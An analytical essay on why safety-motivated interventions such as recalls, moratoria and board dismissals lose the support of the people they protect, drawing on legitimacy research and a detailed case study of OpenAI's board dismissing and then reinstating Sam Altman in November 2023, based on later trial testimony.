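# Why Safety-Motivated Interventions Lose the Support of the People They Are Meant to Protect

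## What a safety-motivated intervention is, and what it means for one to lose legitimacy

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Patients have campaigned for the return of medicines that regulators had withdrawn as dangerous. Scientists have resisted halts to research that some of their colleagues thought too risky.

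In each case somebody attempted a safety-motivated intervention, meaning an action that removes, stops, delays or restricts something, with preventing harm as a main stated or documented reason. Two common kinds are the recall, which removes or repairs a product already in use because of a safety problem, and the moratorium, which temporarily halts a defined activity, either because those who carry it on agree to stop or because an authority makes them. The protected people are those the decision-maker means to keep safe, such as staff, users, patients or the public.

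Because motives are hard to observe, the definition relies on reasons that people stated or wrote down. Some cases are still borderline. Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors, later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, mostly about honesty and resistance to oversight (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She connected these to safety by saying that the stakes were about to get much higher.

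### Four questions about one decision

Arguments about such decisions often run four questions together:

- Did the decision-maker have formal authority, meaning the power to take the decision under law, bylaws or contract?
- Was the decision right on the evidence?
- Did those affected see it as legitimate? That is, did they believe that the decision-maker had the right to decide and did so properly, even if they disliked the result?
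- Did it last?

A false alarm is a warning or precaution after which the feared harm does not occur. It may still have been reasonable, because whether a decision was right depends on what the decision-maker could know at the time.

At OpenAI the four answers differed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that a nonprofit board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. In May 2026 witnesses were still testifying about whether the directors had judged Altman correctly. Most of the staff did not see the decision as legitimate. According to Fortune (2023), more than 500 of 700 employees signed a letter telling the directors that they lacked the competence to oversee the company. The decision did not last either, as Altman was back before the end of the month, and McCauley resigned.

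A decision can also stand for years without anybody believing it is legitimate, as when a company switches off an online service and leaves its users no way to disobey. Acceptance is the broader term for going along with a decision, whether from belief in its legitimacy, from habit or for lack of an alternative.

### Where belief in a right to decide comes from

The sociology of legitimacy starts with Max Weber, who asked in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) why people obey commands. Some obey from habit, others out of self-interest, and others because they are helpless and see no acceptable alternative. Weber thought such motives too unreliable to sustain a system of authority, which also needs people to believe that whoever gives the order has a right to give it. That belief can rest on law, on tradition or on charisma, by which Weber meant devotion to a leader whom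 followers regard as exceptional.

Real cases mix these grounds, as Weber acknowledged, which suggests one way a lawful decision can fail. A board that dismisses a founder relies on law. If the staff follow the founder because of the founder's charisma, the two sides are appealing to different grounds for authority, and citing the bylaws will not settle much.

Weber also considered the people who carry out orders. A ruler whose guards share his interests need not even pretend to helpless subjects that his rule is legitimate, but he still needs the guards to obey him. By the same reasoning, a regulator can outlast angry patients more easily than a board can outlast a workforce that is ready to walk out.

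Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power*, argues that legitimacy has a normative structure as well as a basis in belief, and that anyone who wants to explain or predict the behaviour of the governed has to investigate that structure. This objection to defining legitimacy only by belief has some force, since people can believe in thoroughly bad rulers. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, accept that point but still define legitimacy by belief. They say that legitimacy in this sense does not guarantee that rulers will use power well, and that governments have often invoked it to win support for morally dubious practices. The narrower sense is more useful for safety decisions because it separates whether people accept a decision from whether the decision is correct.

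Weber wrote mainly about rulers and their staffs. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) is about organisations and distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval of what the organisation does, and cognitive legitimacy on the organisation being easy to understand or so familiar that nobody thinks to question it. A regulator that withdraws a drug may have moral legitimacy but lack pragmatic legitimacy with a patient whose pain no other drug relieves. The patient may grant that the regulator is honest and has the right to withdraw the drug, but still oppose the withdrawal.

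Some experimental evidence suggests that cognitive legitimacy, the least obvious of Suchman's forms, matters. In *Beyond Validity Cues*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, Julia Thaler and three co-authors gave 1,866 people in Germany short descriptions of a vaccination programme or a citizen participation process. They varied whether a public body or a private organisation ran it, whether authorities and experts approved, and whether citizens and users approved. Approval raised participants' ratings of how proper the arrangement was, and criticism lowered them. The strongest and most consistent predictor of the ratings was whether the organisation seemed the right kind for the task. The scenarios were hypothetical and involved providing a service, so people may respond differently when something is taken away. Still, the finding fits the common complaint "who are they to decide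 this?", which people can make even about a competent body with all the formal powers it needs.

An intervention may itself prompt people to question the legitimacy of those who make it. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, distinguish organisations that people take for granted from those they have recently examined and found proper, and regard the standing of the second group as less secure. They also describe a model by the management scholar Leigh Tost in which people judge passively until a shock makes them look again. For example, many employees probably couldn't name their company's directors until the directors did something drastic.

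How, then, does an authority earn the belief? The psychologist Tom Tyler has given the most influential answer. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to feel they ought to defer to decisions, and so to follow them voluntarily. Much of that feeling, on Tyler's account, comes from procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision was made as distinct from the fairness of its result. Meares and Tyler (2014), in *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, list what people look for:

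- a chance for all parties to state their views;
- a decision-maker who gets the information needed and weighs it impartially;
- rules that apply in the same way to everyone.

People also take their treatment as a sign of how the authority regards them and their group. Meares and Tyler describe a study that interviewed members of the public about the US Supreme Court and abortion rights. Those who thought the Court's procedures were fair felt obliged to defer to its decisions and did not support efforts to take the issue away from the Court.

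Research links fair treatment to perceived legitimacy, but the evidence that one causes the other is weaker. Levi and colleagues used a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries and found that those who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. This kind of survey can't show whether fair treatment makes people see a government as legitimate or whether people who already trust a government judge its procedures more favourably. People who say they are willing to pay tax also may not pay it. *The limits of procedural justice* raises a similar objection to research on policing. It argues that three decades of work have linked perceived fairness to perceived legitimacy, but offer little evidence that deliberate efforts at fairness substantially improve cooperation, or that fairness matters more than outcomes.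 *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, which updates a 2017 review, reports encouraging results on what citizens think of the police, but its conclusion about crime is largely unchanged. Most of this research concerns police, courts and governments, so applying it to a company board or a drug regulator means assuming that the findings hold there too.

### The coup reading

People give a decision a coup reading when they see it as an improper seizure of power, whether or not the people who made it had formal authority. Political scientists use the word "coup" more strictly. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a dataset of coups since 1950, count only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They class an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Inside a company, people may call a decision a coup even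 if it broke no rule, because it was secret or sudden or because very few people took part.

Opposing sides in a dispute can also both allege a coup. McCauley testified that after the dismissal, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Musk's lawsuit later used the word against the other side, alleging that Microsoft helped engineer a "coup" and seize OpenAI's board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. A listener can learn from the word how the speaker sees the decision, but very little about who had the right to make it.

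Someone who simply disagrees with a decision thinks the decision-maker got the answer wrong, while someone with a coup reading thinks the decision-maker had no right to decide, or to decide in that way. *Procedural justice, institutional legitimacy, and the acceptance of unpopular US Supreme Court decisions* quotes an older hypothesis that people who think particular rulings wrong, and even particular judges unworthy of office, will still accept a court's decisions if they respect it as generally impartial, just and competent. Better evidence may win over someone who disagrees, but it is much less likely to persuade someone who wants the decision-makers gone, as the OpenAI staff did when they made the directors' resignation a condition of staying.

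In practice the two attitudes are hard to tell apart, because people who dislike a result have a motive to find fault with the procedure. One rough check is whether they also objected to the procedure when they liked its result.

### Revolt, evasion and indifference

Protected people can abandon an intervention without ever organising against it, so it helps to separate three forms of failure.

Revolt, in which people organise to reverse the action, is the form of lost legitimacy that makes the news. Petitions, open letters, resignations, lawsuits and lobbying are easy to count but harder to interpret. *Legitimacy Revisited* (Haack, Schilke and Zucker, 2021) distinguishes an individual's own belief that something is appropriate, the apparent collective view, and the actual agreement between individual beliefs. A petition that most colleagues have signed is good evidence of the apparent collective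 view. It is weaker evidence of what each signer thinks, because some people sign when they see that everybody else has. An anonymous survey would be better evidence of individual beliefs.

Evasion means working around the action. A user keeps the old version, a patient orders the drug from abroad, or a laboratory moves the experiment to a country with looser rules. Taxes offer well-documented parallels, such as the development levy in Tanzania and the graduated tax in Uganda, both cited by Levi and colleagues. Most people there thought these taxes grossly unjust, and they met with widespread evasion as well as open resistance. Evaders have reason to hide, so the evidence has to come from compliance rates, inspections or sales on unofficial markets. Tyler said on the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 4* that people will follow the rules while a police officer stands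 in front of them, and that what matters is whether they continue when the officer leaves. (Tyler uses "acceptance" only for the people who continue, which is narrower than the sense defined above.) A large gap between behaviour with and without inspection is a sign of evasion.

When people are indifferent to an intervention, they ignore it. For example, the owner of a car with a faulty part throws away the recall notice and keeps driving. No one protests, so a careless observer could mistake the silence for support. Low response rates would reveal the problem, as would surveys in which few people remember the warning or can say what they were supposed to do. Indifference may be worse for safety than vocal opposition, because opponents have at least heard that somebody thinks there is a danger.

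Silence is the hardest response to interpret because it can come from belief, ignorance or the helplessness that Weber described. Neither surveys nor behaviour alone can distinguish between these causes. *From Judgment to Action* (2026) points out that research on legitimacy has mostly assumed that people act in line with their judgments. When they don't, they may express support in a survey but comply poorly, or comply well while feeling private contempt.

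### Who the protected people are

The phrase "the people they are meant to protect" usually refers to several groups that want different things.

Staff may have money at stake. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that Achiam, a witness from OpenAI, confirmed under cross-examination in 2026 that his equity in the company was worth more than $10 million. An employee can therefore be both one of the protected people and an investor in the activity that the intervention restricts. This financial interest does not make an objection insincere, and Achiam's equity does not explain why hundreds of colleagues signed a letter in 2023.

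When users value what a decision-maker takes away, it matters who bears the risk. A patient who wants a withdrawn drug back would bear most of the danger, and may know better than the regulator what the relief is worth. But when a laboratory works on a dangerous virus, much of the danger falls on people who live nearby and have never heard of the experiment, so the scientists' willingness to continue cannot substitute for the neighbours' consent.

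Those outsiders often have no voice, because they cannot resign from a company that does not employ them or boycott a product they never bought. Deephouse and colleagues treat legitimacy as something that particular audiences confer, including the state, the professions, the media and public opinion, and they note that these audiences can apply conflicting standards. So the claim that an intervention "lost legitimacy" is incomplete without a named audience. The revolt at OpenAI showed that the staff had turned against the board, but it gave almost no evidence of how the rest of humanity, whom the company's mission was to benefit, viewed the board.

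### Why famous failures mislead

The best-known interventions are the ones that went badly, partly because people notice legitimacy more readily when it is absent. Deephouse and colleagues quote the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who made this point in 1978 and explained that attacks and comments follow when legitimacy is missing. Scholars have the same bias, and Deephouse and colleagues say there is very little research on how organisations maintain legitimacy because stability offers theorists little drama.

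Studying only the interventions that provoked a revolt can be misleading. Suppose decision-makers carry out 1,000 safety interventions, 900 without consulting anybody and 100 after consultation, and 1% of each kind provoke a revolt. Newspapers then report ten revolts, nine of which followed a failure to consult. Consultation made no difference in this example, but a reader who saw only those reports would naturally conclude that failing to consult causes revolts. The only way to avoid this mistake is to also count the interventions that provoked no revolt, such as recalls that owners obeyed and moratoria that scientists kept, and to check how often decision-makers made the same choices in those cases.

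## How OpenAI's board lost its staff in November 2023

Most of the evidence about the days when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk alleged that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but by then most of the people involved had testified and the court had unsealed thousands of pages of documents.

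The witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier, and few of them were neutral. Ilya Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and then changed sides. When he gave his deposition in October 2025, he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had founded another AI company. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were defending their own votes as directors.

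### The board's power over the company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital through a for-profit arm, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. OpenAI (2023) said in its statement announcing Altman's departure that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. The Mendocino Voice reported McCauley's testimony that when she joined the board in 2018, she understood this structure as a way to resist pressure from investors.

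By November 2023 the board had six directors. Three were insiders: Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, Toner, who worked at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, and under bylaws dating from 2016, the four did not have to warn the other two or hold a formal meeting.

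Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Sutskever and Brockman were the only shareholders with a vote on the board. Microsoft had invested $13 billion. It was due 49% of the profits, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Hundreds of employees also held equity. Microsoft and these employees stood to lose a great deal if the board made a mistake, but the board did not need their permission to act.

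### The complaints about Altman

Murati had put her complaints to Altman in writing more than a year earlier. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022 in which Murati wrote of "constant panic" and endless pressure to change priorities and move people around. She asked Altman to bring concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. At the trial she testified that he had told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

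Sutskever had his own grievances. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Bloomberg reported that Altman had also reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023.

The independent directors had come to think Altman did not want them to supervise him. Toner learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. D'Angelo heard at a dinner about possible conflicts of interest in OpenAI's startup fund, and when he asked about them, the board discovered that Altman owned the fund. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner testified that D'Angelo's business clearly did not meet the directors' agreed test for conflicts, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. The directors were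 also deadlocked for months over whether to add an expert in AI safety. In the extracts Heath published, Toner says Altman generally proposed candidates with a commercial background instead.

In October 2023 the dispute turned to Toner, who had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. Altman told him that McCauley also wanted Toner to go, but McCauley denied having said so. About a month later, Sutskever and Toner voted on the same side.

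In her deposition McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's slowness over adding a safety expert to the board;
- his claim that a safety board, which reviewed new models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4;
- his failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that board's review;
- his failure to tell the directors before ChatGPT came out;
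- his claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave;
- his claim that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

A lawyer read these out one at a time, and McCauley said yes to each. That is good evidence that they mattered to her, but she might have given a different list if someone had asked why she voted as she did.

### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever testified that the independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He sent them a 52-page memo, which opened with the allegation that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

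Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, and he used a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He said he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. That fear was understandable after the attempt to move D'Angelo off the board. If Altman had heard that four directors were preparing to dismiss him, he could have called on investors and staff before they voted.

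But secrecy also meant that hardly anybody checked the evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and some of what she passed on was hearsay. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, and she had apparently heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, or to most of the other people named in the memo, and when asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

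He did suggest in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. At the deposition, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not say that any of the allegations had turned out to be false.

The directors also acted without hearing Altman's or Brockman's side. Toner acknowledged this, and that the board had not looked at the two men's personnel files or consulted Microsoft or any other investor or customer, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Meares and Tyler list a chance to be heard first among the things people look for in a fair procedure.

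Accounts of the memo's length differ. The memo about Altman that lawyers showed Sutskever as an exhibit was 52 pages long. In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The New Yorker probably counted other material too, perhaps including the memo about Brockman, which Sutskever's lawyers had but had not handed over when he testified.

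### From the vote to the reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive.

The directors told Altman by video call around noon on Friday, a few minutes before the dismissal took effect. According to the same live blog (Lopatto and Field, 2026), Altman testified that they told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He said he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop. Brockman learned in an eight-minute call that he had lost his board seat, but he did not learn why.

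The public statement was hardly more informative. The board said that after "a deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Sutskever testified that the directors had chosen that phrase carefully, but they gave no example of what it referred to. The board also praised Murati at length, predicted a "seamless transition" and announced that Brockman would stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Pachocki and two other researchers.

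Microsoft's executives heard about the dismissal one minute before the announcement, Axios reported. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he got no details about the reasons and that the board struck him as "sort of amateur city", according to Lopatto (2026). He phoned Brockman to ask whether something terrible had happened, and Brockman said no.

Sutskever had to defend the decision at an all-staff meeting, where he denied that it was a hostile takeover, so the idea that it was a coup was already circulating. The "evil coup" calls that McCauley described may partly explain this, though she knew of them only second-hand. Employees could also have reached the same view on their own, since four people had removed the company's leader without warning.

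Over the weekend, the company's management ruled out "malfeasance" in an internal memo that Axios obtained. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back but then missed the deadline. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Anthropic saw practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

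Toner made her best-known remark at a meeting with the executives after the dismissal. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, as Sutskever remembered it, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more bluntly than that. This is a defensible reading of the charter. OpenAI's mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and a company could conceivably be so dangerous that the mission would require closing it. Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" of that kind, but he thought they definitely did not apply in November 2023. The remark must have alarmed executives who were trying to hold the company together, because it implied that threats to leave would not move the board.

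On Sunday morning Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues an account of the affair that began by describing a personal conflict, saying Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices that day to negotiate, and Murati was planning to rehire them both. The board issued a second statement, which blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" for undermining its supervision of the company, but it still gave no example. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

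The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. The Information reported that dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Field's report quotes many of the 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, Murati replied that they were "directionally very bad". She said that the directors had taken her through all their reasons he could not be chief executive. He offered to walk away if that would help. Altman also knew about the employees' letter before the board received it. He asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone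 quits".

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced a new research team under Altman, and the letter became public. The signers wrote that the board's actions had "undermined our mission and company", and they threatened to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. They also complained that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests. Murati was the first to sign. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever also signed, and tweeted that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. That morning Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".

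News of a deal came on Tuesday, and by 22 November Altman was back as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Two new members joined him on the board, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation, which found in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

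Reports differ on how many employees signed, but every count is over 90% of the staff. Axios gave 745 out of 770 on 21 November, Field writes of more than 750, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, gives more than 700 out of about 770. Field's figure may be a slightly later count or loose rounding.

### Altman's account

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that the call had completely shocked him. He described the days that followed as a "fog of war" in which he watched people quit a company he had spent years building. He said that going to Microsoft would have been easier and made him a lot of money, but that he cared about the mission and the people. He said he was sorry about "the misunderstandings" with the board.

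Altman testified that he had never received any money from the startup fund. He said he had held the position only temporarily, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. This answers the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but does not really answer Toner's complaint that he had let the directors treat him as financially independent without telling them about the fund.

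Altman's objection to the procedure is harder to dismiss, because the directors' own testimony supports it. Nobody showed him the allegations or asked for his reply, and some of them relied on what one executive had heard from another. The directors never found out whether he would have used a chance to reply to clear up a few points or to organise against the board, as Sutskever feared.

### Whether the dismissal was about safety

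Several of the people involved have explained the dismissal without citing safety as a reason. Toner attributed it to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single action (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Shear denied at the time that a disagreement had caused the removal. The opening allegation in Sutskever's memo concerns lying and the treatment of executives.

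Other evidence suggests that safety was a concern. Three of McCauley's six incidents concerned reviews of new models, and a fourth concerned the search for a safety expert. Murati's criticisms also went beyond ordinary management. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Sutskever said at the trial that Altman's conduct made it harder to create safe artificial general intelligence.

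The two accounts are compatible. The directors had few employees of their own and relied on Altman to tell them whether the company was following its safety procedures, so they could not fulfil the nonprofit's purpose if they could not believe him. On this view, they dismissed him for dishonesty, which was serious because of its implications for safety. The documents barely support calling the dismissal a safety-motivated intervention, and there is little evidence that anyone was in danger. In the best-documented incident, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, Murati checked with Kwon, found that his account did not match Altman's, and testified that she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

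The board did not explain any of this to the staff. In its first statement, it mentioned OpenAI's mission but not safety reviews, India or GPT-4 Turbo. So the revolt is not evidence that employees considered a safety argument and rejected it. Some employees valued the old board's safety experience, including Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI. She testified that after the reinstatement she worried that the new directors lacked that experience.

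### Why the staff revolted

The strength of the reaction surprised Sutskever. The Wall Street Journal had reported that he expected employees to cheer. He denied this under oath, saying he had "not expected them to feel strongly either way". He also admitted that the process "was rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience. Both admissions are odd, because he had worked with these colleagues for years and had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year.

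Observers have offered at least half a dozen explanations for the revolt. Comparing the employees who signed the letter with those who did not could help test these explanations, but if Axios's figures are right, only about 25 people did not sign, far too few for a useful comparison. The remaining evidence is the order of events and the behaviour of the few people whose motives the trial exposed.

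Many people blame the board's loss of staff support on its failure to give convincing reasons. The signers of the employee letter explicitly objected to the process, and Murati testified that it was neither trustworthy nor transparent. The board's first statement was vague enough to start widespread speculation, including about whether Altman had committed a crime. Management then ruled out malfeasance, which ended the worst rumours but probably weakened the board's position. Employees had now been told that Altman had been less than candid about something that wasn't malfeasance, which gave them little reason to accept his sudden removal.

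Not knowing the board's reasons may well have led hundreds of employees to sign, but it cannot explain the two most damaging signatures, Sutskever's and Murati's. Sutskever had written the case against Altman, and Murati had supplied most of the evidence for it, so they knew more about the board's reasons than any other signer.

Employees had a strong financial motive to oppose the dismissal. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let staff with equity sell shares for cash. The Information reported that the dismissal had put the sale at risk. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire most of the team, Lightcap estimated in a text message that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages about $32 million each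 across 770 people, although the real holdings were certainly very unequal and the total may have included people who had already left.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. Brockman, Pachocki and the two other researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. If they had mainly wanted to protect the share sale, they would have had good reason to stay and keep quiet. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, though with about $4 billion at stake he would have found it hard to admit such a worry. The sale went ahead after Altman's return. Employees needed OpenAI to survive whether they wanted the money or believed in the mission, so their signatures could have come from either motive or both.

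Toner has argued that fear played a part, saying in May 2024 that many employees had been afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever's precautions with his memos show that at least one very senior person was wary of what Altman might do if he found out about them. Fear became a more plausible motive over the weekend. On Friday Altman had no job and no obvious way back, so employees had little reason to fear him. By Monday it was plausible that he would soon be in charge again, at OpenAI or Microsoft. A missing name was also conspicuous by then, and some people will sign a letter only once enough of their colleagues have. However, Toner had lost her board seat in the revolt and may not be a neutral source. Nobody surveyed the staff anonymously, so it is impossible to say how many signed out of fear.

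Loyalty to Altman may explain the first resignations better than it explains a letter signed by almost everyone. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online to show that they wanted him back. In Weber's terms, they were following a charismatic leader against a board that relied on its bylaws. But the slogan many of them posted, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was about the staff and did not mention Altman. Murati signed the letter even though she had complained about his leadership for over a year, and she later testified that the problems continued after he came back.

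Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. A petition alone carries little risk for its signers and can be ignored, but Microsoft offered to hire the entire staff under the leader they wanted, so they could all leave and go on working together. Microsoft did not start the exodus, though. Lopatto and Field report that, according to Brockman's testimony, he and several colleagues began planning a new company with Altman soon after they quit, and becoming a startup inside Microsoft was a later option. Nadella said he was concerned that they would launch a competitor and wanted to "hang onto the band", one way or another. His offer also made room for the other 700 or so employees, including those who would never have risked joining a startup.

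By then the strongest reason to sign may have been that so many others were likely to leave. Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Murati said much the same at the trial, and again at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, where she said the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. This is the only explanation that fits both of them, since someone could believe every word of the memo and still want Altman back if the alternative was a company with no staff. It may also explain why the revolt grew so fast, though not why the first people left. Each resignation made collapse more likely, which gave the people who remained another reason to demand Altman's return, whatever they thought of him.

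Toner believes that the decision might have held if Murati had stood behind it. Field reports that Murati had told the board she did not want to be interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", and thought Murati failed to see that her own support would legitimize the decision. Murati also seemed "totally uninterested", Toner said, in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

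Toner's argument has some merit. Employees who saw Murati's name at the top of the letter did not know that much of the evidence against Altman had come from her, and knowing this might have made some of them hesitate. But the argument is also convenient for Toner, because it shifts the blame from the directors to an executive who had never agreed to the role they gave her. Murati's written complaints asked Altman to communicate better, and complaining about a chief executive, even bitterly and with screenshots, is very different from asking the board to dismiss him.

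Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, defended the dismissal on the first day, but the staff were unmoved. He was at a disadvantage because the board had kept his memos secret and much of what they described had happened to other people. Murati could have told her colleagues firsthand what Altman had said to her about the safety review and how she found out it was untrue.

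## Establishing the right to act

OpenAI's bylaws let four directors dismiss Altman, but most of the staff did not think the dismissal was legitimate, at least not in the way it was done. Anyone planning a safety-motivated intervention is less likely to lose support like this if they first establish where their mandate comes from, whether the people affected know about it and accept it, how good the evidence is, who stands to gain, and whose views will be heard.

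### Mandate, evidence and interests

A mandate is permission to act on somebody's behalf. A drug regulator gets its mandate from a statute, and a board of directors gets one from bylaws. People can also grant a mandate by vote or contract. Some people who intervene for safety have no mandate and justify acting by their knowledge of a danger that others have missed. That knowledge is an excellent reason to warn people, but it does not by itself entitle anybody to decide for them.

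A mandate also works better if people have heard of it. Regulators occasionally withdraw drugs, so doctors know they have that power. OpenAI's nonprofit board had controlled the company for years without dismissing a chief executive, and an unused power can look newly invented when it is first used. One simple precaution is to announce the power, and the grounds for using it, before there is a dispute. If people object then, the actor learns something useful with little harm done. OpenAI's directors faced a further difficulty because their mandate was to benefit humanity in general, and humanity as a whole had no way to confirm it.

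Evidence matters for legitimacy as well as for getting the decision right, because opponents will eventually examine it. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on second-hand reports. Showing the evidence to someone with a reason to find fault with it would have helped. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) criticised researchers who gave flu viruses new abilities in order to study them. When challenged, these researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments about the importance of knowledge. People who want to stop research can make the same mistake by checking their fears only with others who share them.

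Conflicts of interest, whether from money, rivalry or the prospect of a bigger job, give people a reason to doubt a decision whatever its merits. The OpenAI directors had no equity, which removed one conflict but also meant they had little to lose if the company collapsed. This may have reassured outsiders but worried the staff. Few decision-makers can remove all their conflicts, but they can disclose the ones that remain before their opponents do.

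### What a chance to speak achieves

The surveys that link fair treatment to legitimacy cannot easily separate the value of speaking from the value of getting one's way. In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate the two. They gave 179 undergraduates a task and a goal for how much of it to complete. Some students could give their opinions before the experimenter set the goal, others only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest not at all.

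Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke too late to affect the goal, and then those who had no say. Feeling in control of the result explained some but not all of the benefit of speaking. People seem to want a hearing partly to influence the result and partly for its own sake, perhaps because, as Tyler argues, it shows that the authority takes them seriously.

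The conditions of this experiment were very different from those in a boardroom or a drug ban. The students had little at stake, and presumably none of them doubted that the experimenter could set the goal. They also had no way of using the hearing against the experimenter, whereas Sutskever feared that Altman would use any warning to stop the vote. The researchers measured how fair the procedure seemed, which is different from whether people will go along with a decision that leaves them worse off.

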